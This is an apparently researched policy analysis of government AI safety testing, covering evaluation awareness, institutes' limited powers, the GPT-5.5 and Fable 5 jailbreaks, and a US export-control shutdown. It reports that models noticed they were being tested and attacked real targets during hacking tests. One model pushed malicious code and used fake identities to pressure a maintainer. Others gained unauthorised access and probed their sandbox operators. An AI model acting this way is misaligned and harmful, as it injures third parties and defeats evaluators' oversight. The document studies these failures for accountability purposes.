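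Later figures are much higher. On 2 December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), drawing on its tests before release. In 96% of runs in one of those tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The tests differed from those on Opus 4.5, so the rise from 17% to 96% doesn't cleanly measure change, but the second figure still looks like bad news for the testers.

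A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model often mentions that it may be in a test. Suppose testers watch 500 runs and see no misbehaviour. At face value, that rules out a misbehaviour rate above 0.6% with 95% confidence. But if the model mentions a possible test in 480 of the runs (96%), only 20 remain without any such sign, and 20 clean runs rule out only rates above 14% at the same confidence level.

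That calculation gives too little weight to the 480, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. It may also give too much weight to the 20, since a model may not write down everything it takes into account. According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models it had tested before was about six minutes. Reasoning text that never mentions a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model didn't suspect one. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December post, that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

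How much to discount a clean test result depends on how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and the evidence on this is limited. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* describes experiments in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI reasoning models. When they removed awareness of being tested, the rate of covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks its instructions, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted awareness, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Suspicion therefore reduced covert actions substantially in those models but did not eliminate them. If the same held for Mythos 5.2, a clean result would still be some evidence of good behaviour, but weaker evidence than it seemed.

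Nobody appears to have established that it holds. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The card offers little or no estimate of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the favorable results in the rest of the card.

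Capability tests are less distorted when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that suspects a test of its hacking skills still gets an accurate score unless it deliberately holds back. Models do have reason to be suspicious. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software safely. Although the institute had taken some precautions, the agent identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place.

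### The July 2026 incident

Testing can also cause the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent. In late July 2026, UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models while comparing two simulated computer networks that it used for hacking tests. The set-up was the institute's standard one, though the test was not tied to a particular launch. The models had open internet access, as a human attacker would, and the developers' filters against hacking were off.

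UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of the 122 runs, models took action against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

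The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. No one had been watching the evaluation live. Some runs had a faulty task description, which led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. But the agent also broke the rules in runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge.

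An earlier misconfigured test had given UK AISI a warning. During that test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The institute described the incident in its report on cheating, published on 21 July. It later admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for older models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

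The incident also shows that a few clean runs prove little. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. At that rate, a tester who ran the challenge five times would have seen no misconduct about 31% of the time. The five models with no recorded misconduct shared the other 44 runs, about nine each, and nine clean runs can't rule out a rate of 28%. The test therefore doesn't firmly establish that any one of those five behaves better than Mythos 5. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

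In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the evaluation in simulation to examine whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less marked results in other developers' models. A model that suspects a test may therefore behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks no real people are involved. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count misconduct as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation, which seems right because that belief did not protect the maintainer.

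Newer models behaved better in the follow-up work, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or better recognition of tests. Either cause would produce the same test results but very different behaviour after testing.

This problem has also occurred in testing outside UK AISI. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases.

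After the July incident, the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, as it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the pause, developers could not have the institute run those tests on a model before launching it. The new controls make testing safer, but each restriction can also make a low score harder to trust.

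## What can an institute do when its findings are worrying or inconclusive?

An institute with a worrying result can tell people about it, ask the developer to fix the problem, or stop working with the developer, but it can't order anyone to act. In its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), UK AISI described its testing as "a secondary check" and told developers that it didn't guarantee the accuracy of its feedback. None of the three British memoranda has a clause on what should follow a bad result, and NIST mentions only voluntary improvements to products. That leaves six options, listed here from mildest to strongest.

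| Option | Who decides | What the published terms provide | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer privately | The institute | General promises to share information | Yes, routinely |
| Ask for a fix and test again | The developer, which must make the fix and supply the new version | No duty to do either | Yes, in 2025; incomplete for GPT-5.5 in 2026 |
| Publish | The institute, within limits of confidentiality | No clause | Yes, by UK AISI; CAISI had stopped by August 2026 |
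| Warn ministers or security agencies | The institute | Feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce in the US; no clause in the UK | Yes |
| Decline to vouch for the model | The institute | No clause, and neither institute certifies models | GPT-5.5 is the closest case |
| End cooperation | Either side | The British memoranda are non-binding; the US summaries have no exit terms | No known case of an institute doing so |

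### How much force each option has

Institutes routinely tell developers about the problems they find. The UK government says UK AISI uses its findings in its day-to-day dealings with AI companies and also shares them with national security partners and other governments. Even telling the developer, the mildest step, can be awkward when a finding might bear on national security, and in 2024 UK AISI was still working out how to do it. CAISI probably has the same difficulty when it tests in a classified setting, since a company's engineers may lack the clearance to read the result they are supposed to act on.

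An institute that asks for a repair depends on the developer to change its safeguards and then to give the testers a working copy of the changed version while there is still time to attack it again. The institute can press for both, but no published term requires the developer to do either.

In principle, an institute can put pressure on a developer by publishing its findings without the developer's consent. UK AISI aims to publish only "a select portion" of its results and holds back proprietary, sensitive and security-related information. No published terms specify who decides if the institute and a developer disagree about what is proprietary. UK AISI has still published unfavourable results. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other systems depend on, more often than earlier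 OpenAI models had. Jailbreaks are harder to publish because a full account of one that hasn't been fixed would help attackers. The institute can instead report that a jailbreak exists and how long it took to find, without describing the method.

Ministers can spread a warning much more widely than a research body can. In April 2026, the week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the Science Secretary, Liz Kendall, and the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, cited UK AISI's tests of it in an *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*. The institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at attacking computer systems than any model it had assessed before, according to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, then wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation but called the model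 "incrementally more capable", which may have alarmed companies less than the ministers' letter did.

Both letters went to organisations that criminals might attack. This is a sensible use of a bad result, because a business can strengthen its own systems whatever the developer decides. But the letters don't oblige the developer to do anything, and British ministers have no more power than the institute to stop a release.

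An institute that never vouches for models conveys little by declining to vouch for a particular one. To convey more, it has to state publicly what it tried to confirm and couldn't.

Ending cooperation would hurt the institute more than the developer. The institute would lose early access to the model, while the developer would lose some free expert testing and a favourable line in a system card. A developer can therefore threaten to end cooperation more credibly than the institute can. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that UK AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that an institute without this access misses the period before launch when a developer can still change its safeguards.

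### What UK AISI found in GPT-5.5

In April 2026, UK AISI used several of these options on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the institute two versions to test for hacking ability. One was a "representative launch checkpoint", a saved version close to the one the public would get, and the other refused fewer requests.

UK AISI tests models on 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute also tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model started without any passwords and had to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed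 it in 2 of 10 attempts. Only Mythos Preview had done so before, in 3 of 10.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives slightly lower figures from the same institute, 66.7% on the expert tasks and one completed network attack in ten attempts. The sources don't explain the difference, but it matters little beside the fact that the model completed the attack at all. All these percentages would fit a set of 21 expert tasks, in which case the gap would be about one task, and the card's margin of error is about 16 percentage points. One success in ten network attempts is compatible with a true rate from well below 1% to nearly 45%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%.

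The card also reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks at least once when it had five tries at each, a test closer to an attacker's position. The institute found that performance was still improving when the model reached the testers' computing limit, so an attacker who could afford more computing might do better.

The result was less worrying because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI judged that the result may indicate an ability to attack small company networks with weak security from start to finish without human help, once the attacker has a way in. GPT-5.5 also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, as every other model had up to then.

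CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before launch. The model beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's benchmarks, but specialists who tested it by hand saw only a marginal increase in ability over GPT-5.3-Codex. In biology, CAISI found no broad increase in capabilities relevant to national security. OpenAI reported these results in a few sentences of the system card.

None of these results settled what a developer should do. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed about equally in UK AISI's tests, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of users, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. The Decoder wondered whether Anthropic had been unnecessarily cautious or had lacked the computing power for a wider release.

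OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 by its own Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, which has a "High" and a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can develop working attacks on many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Attacking a small, undefended network is far below that level, so UK AISI's result was compatible with OpenAI's decision to class the model as High. For a model classed as High, the question was whether the safeguards were good enough.

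### A fix that UK AISI could not verify

To guard against misuse for hacking, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, ran a two-stage automatic monitor that could block dangerous answers, and could restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Security professionals who proved their identity could apply for a version with fewer limits. For everyone else, the monitor was supposed to block the most sensitive kinds of help.

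UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak. With it, the model produced prohibited content in response to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. But the version it provided to UK AISI had a configuration problem, and the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked.

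The Decoder placed this problem in the "deployed version", which would suggest that the public's copy was also faulty. OpenAI's phrase, "the version provided", more naturally refers to the testers' copy. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* does not settle which copy was affected, so there is no good reason to assume that the released safeguards had the same fault.

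OpenAI gave dates for some of the outside tests (SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had the model from 2 to 9 April) but not for UK AISI's work. The order of events is still clear, because OpenAI described the jailbreak, the changes and the missing verification in the card it released with the model.

| Step | Date | Relation to the release |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI tests the model and finds the jailbreak | Not published | Before |
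| OpenAI changes the safeguards | Not published | Before |
| The configuration problem prevents verification | Not published | Before |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 and publishes the system card | 23 April 2026 | Same day |
| UK AISI publishes its evaluation | 30 April 2026 | A week after |

OpenAI updated the card on 24 April to add information about safeguards for business customers who connect their own software to the model. If it also added the passage on UK AISI then, the timeline would shift by only a day. The last date, 30 April, is when the programmer Simon Willison linked to the institute's evaluation and noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available (Willison, 2026).

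OpenAI launched the model knowing that UK AISI had broken its safeguards and had not been able to check the repair. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card on launch day, and UK AISI repeated a week later that it had not confirmed the fix. This is the closest the institute has come to publicly declining to vouch for a model's safeguards. The disclosure informed customers but came too late to affect the launch.

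OpenAI did have other evidence, from separate groups of outside testers who had attacked the same safeguards. It reported that its final launch configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified from those campaigns. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. But OpenAI did not report whether UK AISI's jailbreak, the one known to have worked on every request, still got through. The changes may have stopped it completely, but the published evidence doesn't show whether they did.

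A minimal retest should have been quick, since running a known jailbreak again on a properly configured version would presumably take less than the six hours experts needed to invent it. A good retest takes longer because the testers also have to try variations. A developer can block one attack without fixing the underlying weakness, in which case a slightly changed version of the attack will still work.

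### The repairs of 2025

An institute can work with the developer to fix the weaknesses it finds, as UK AISI did with OpenAI in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in two forthcoming products that May. These were ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the GPT-5 model. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The two teams met roughly once a week until OpenAI had released the agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

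OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses during that time. It fixed some by changing the product's engineering and others by changing how it enforced its rules, and it trained some of its automatic filters further. It gave the testers internal policy documents, versions without certain guardrails, and access to the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

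After the repairs, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing them now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker in the process. OpenAI reported that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. That conclusion is modest, but it rests on a comparison of attacks made before and after the repairs, which was missing for GPT-5.5.

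CAISI's work that summer led to a faster fix, but with less evidence that it worked. The American institute had early access to ChatGPT Agent but made its main attacks on the released product. It found two previously unknown flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Its demonstration worked about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI did not mention any retest by CAISI, so the public has only the company's word that the fix worked.

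Anthropic described a similar partnership with both institutes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It gave the institutes several versions of its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect and block jailbreaks, before deploying them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these individually. It redesigned the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have blocked that attack but not others like it.

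Anthropic also gave the institutes later versions as it made improvements, so they could check earlier repairs. The teams were in touch daily during critical periods. Anthropic did not publish a result for each repair. It acknowledged that the government testers had recently produced another effective universal jailbreak, which it was using to make further improvements.

These accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to choose examples that ended well. The governments added little of their own. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credited the depth of access the institute had received and referred readers to the companies' posts. NIST (2025) did the same and described the results as "concrete security improvements". Still, both institutes publicly endorsed the accounts, and the companies admitted to some embarrassing weaknesses.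 It is reasonable to believe that the repairs were real, but less certain how well each one held up.

### What a retest adds

An example with invented numbers shows the value of a retest. Suppose that four out of five repairs of this kind work, and that a retest catches nine out of ten of the failures. Before the retest, there is a 20% chance that the hole is still open. If the repaired version passes, the chance falls to 0.02 / (0.80 + 0.02), or about 2.4%. If the testers can't retest, it stays at 20%.

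An inconclusive retest therefore gives no reassurance, even if the developer worked hard on the repair. The real probabilities for GPT-5.5 are unknown. OpenAI's tests against other jailbreaks presumably lowered the risk somewhat, but they are a weaker check than retrying the attack that had succeeded.

In both 2025 and 2026, UK AISI was able to break OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI was willing to change them. Much of the difference between the two years' outcomes seems to come from the schedule. OpenAI had deliberately not tied the 2025 biosecurity work to one launch, so if something went wrong in one session, the teams could return to it the next week. It also built special configurations for the testers as results came in. In April 2026, the testers had a faulty configuration and the launch went ahead anyway. OpenAI had concluded in 2025 that ongoing collaborations could be more valuable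 than one-off evaluations before a launch.

A developer that wants credit for a retested fix has to give the testers the final configuration, or something demonstrably equivalent, and leave enough time to rerun the test if the first run fails for technical reasons. The testers, not the developer, then need to report the result. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the fix withstood a new attack or the developer only believes it would.

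### Who has to prove what when time runs out

If testing is unfinished on launch day, the developer can release the model without showing the institute that it is safe. To get a delay, the institute would have to persuade the developer that the model is dangerous enough to hold back.

Release is the default because the testing agreements do not require companies to get permission before launching a model, and the published terms give the institute no right to more time if a test fails. UK AISI accepts this division of labour and has described the companies as "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". The institute issues no certificates, so a developer with an incomplete test is not missing any formal approval.

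The lack of an agreed standard makes it harder for an institute to argue for delaying a release. In 2024 UK AISI was working on capability thresholds, which would specify in advance the test results that should trigger protective measures, and it wanted to agree with companies on what those measures should be. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the definition of acceptable risks as a gap, along with safety evidence before release and a "power to stop". Without a threshold, an institute that asks for another week can only argue that more testing might find something, while the company can point to a launch date, waiting customers and its own safety group's approval.

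Incentives also discourage delay. A delay costs the developer money immediately, while much of the harm from a model that can hack would fall on other people. An institute that often asked for delays might also worry that the developer would withhold its next model, although no public evidence shows that this worry influenced UK AISI's handling of GPT-5.5.

Some arguments for releasing by default are good. Defenders benefit from a model that finds weaknesses in software. OpenAI also runs GPT-5.5 on its own computers, so it can strengthen the safeguards after launch, as it did within a day for the flaws CAISI found in 2025. But customers are still at risk until a flaw is fixed, and the developer of an open-weight model can't repair or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

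A government also couldn't simply require developers to prove that their models are safe. Failed attacks can't prove that a model is harmless, so a strict version of that rule would prevent every release. Testers can also be at fault when a test isn't finished. If developers had needed a completed test to launch, UK AISI's pause in hacking tests after its July 2026 incident would have delayed companies that had done nothing wrong.

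A narrower rule would avoid most of this. If testers find a universal jailbreak, the developer could have to show that the same attack and close variants no longer work on the version it plans to release. A time limit would prevent slow testers from holding up the release, and it could be paused during delays the developer caused. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to wait until a working configuration of GPT-5.5 was ready, perhaps for only a few days, because OpenAI had supplied the faulty version.

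In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that UK AISI's approach was failing to give appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for statutory powers to replace voluntary testing. OpenAI has since asked governments to set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and has argued that meeting them should take priority over faster progress.

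A developer could adopt a rule like this without waiting for governments. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI wrote that it "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards", but set no date for the missing retest. SecureBio, which had tested slightly different versions from the one released, did plan to rerun its biology tests on the public model.

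## How did the US government stop a model it had already tested?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Officials used export-control law, which is unrelated to the testing agreements, to stop Fable 5. They acted after Amazon's researchers reported a way past the model's safeguards. UK AISI had already found its own way past some of the same safeguards, and Anthropic had published that finding on launch day.

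### What testers found before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the protections against hacking removed, to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 was for the general public. Classifiers (automatic filters) screened its conversations and normally passed any hacking request they detected to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A Fable 5 user therefore had roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.8 while the classifiers worked. Someone who got past them could use the strongest hacking model Anthropic had evaluated, according to its *System Card* (2026).

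UK AISI tested Mythos 5's abilities and safeguards. Early versions of the model completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. No model had completed a newer simulation that included some basic defences, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model. It failed the simulation of an industrial control system, which the earlier Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. Overall, it performed about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April.

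UK AISI received the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks, in which the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to complete a whole attack, and they were still modifying the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model. The institute said its results were interim and came from "a compressed testing window", and it warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreak took.

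In its launch post, Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI "has made progress towards" a universal jailbreak. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic accurately wrote that no tester had yet found one, but did not mention UK AISI's progress.

Anthropic's system card also gives the results of other attacks on the hacking safeguards:

| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
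|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One method that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, after five days' work to adapt it, and jailbreaks on some simpler tasks |
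| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on one ransomware task | About 20 hours, no success |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | No compliance with harmful single requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

UK AISI got further in a few days than the public bounty did in 100,000 attempts. The comparison isn't exact, but bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked it, and a serious attacker would want to do both. Anthropic had expected its classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". UK AISI's partial success took about that long, so another week of testing might well have shown whether Anthropic was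 right.

Much less is known about the American tests. Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), another source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that officials had not objected.

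All three accounts come from Anthropic's side. As far as outsiders can tell, the testing agreements contain no approval step, so "approval" may mean only that nobody objected. The system card has separate sections on UK AISI's tests but none on CAISI's, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI missed the problem, saw it and thought it minor, or never looked for it.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 that week. They used prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

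*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

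It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the information. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Some officials already wanted to restrict Anthropic before Amazon's report, which probably gave them an occasion to do so. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of Claude was also unresolved.

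The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar but was still advising the White House, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and was told nothing more about the threat. By both accounts, Anthropic kept the models running until it received a formal order.

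The order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

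### The is-informed letter

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It normally does this by publishing a rule or adding the item to a list. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by privately sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named item immediately and without public comment.

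Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to stop companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign national in the world.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation that allows Commerce to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used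 the second power before.

The letter applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. This rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If a company lets a Canadian engineer on a work visa read controlled source code in San Francisco, that counts as an export to Canada.

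The rule therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. As worded, the letter also covered UK AISI, which had not finished testing the same safeguards. It is unclear whether the institute could continue its tests during the ban.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

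Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that the government could be trying to control.

The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model and let anybody with enough computing power run a copy. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use Fable 5, so a control on them would affect some of the company's employees but almost none of its customers.

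The government could also treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. However, Lutnick's letter named the models without listing particular answers or the controlled items they would help someone build.

The remaining reading is that the letter covers access, meaning the ability to send a prompt and get a reply. Only this reading explains the letter's breadth, but it is also the hardest to defend. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. BIS had also issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown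 noted that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The best argument for the government's reading is based on distillation, in which somebody sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. With enough access, this might transfer much of the model's ability without moving the weights. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program. A skilled engineer can sometimes do that, but the regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's reply a controlled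 release when the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make a finished program one.

Another weak point was that the regulation on military intelligence applies to a defined set of countries, but the licence requirement applied to Britain and Japan as well as China. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked who had carried out the technical evaluations and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

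Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", while Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. On the published arguments, the claim that access is an export looks weak, and a narrower order aimed at users in China and Russia would have been easier to justify.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Doubts about its legality had made no practical difference by then, because Anthropic had complied in under five hours. Few companies would keep a product running and wait for a judge while a cabinet secretary was threatening criminal penalties.

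### No review by other departments

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Cutting off a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people therefore required less formal consultation than an ordinary licence application.

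Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call. He said officials had relied on their own assessment of the dangers of letting the model spread, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department, CAISI, handled assessments.

That answer could mean that CAISI assessed Fable 5 before Lutnick signed the letter, or only that CAISI is the office that does such work. By Anthropic's account, CAISI later judged the company's safeguards very favourably, so it would be useful to know whether any earlier assessment supported the ban.

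### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He gave no evidence that such users had access or that the jailbreak would help them. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, but Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

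Sacks made the fuller public case, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *American Government Takes Down Claude*. He argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, the public has Mythos. Anthropic had itself told everybody that Mythos was too dangerous to release, so he thought it could hardly dismiss a hole in the guardrails as minor. This is a fair point about the design, because a company that releases a dangerous model with guardrails relies mostly on them to prevent harm.

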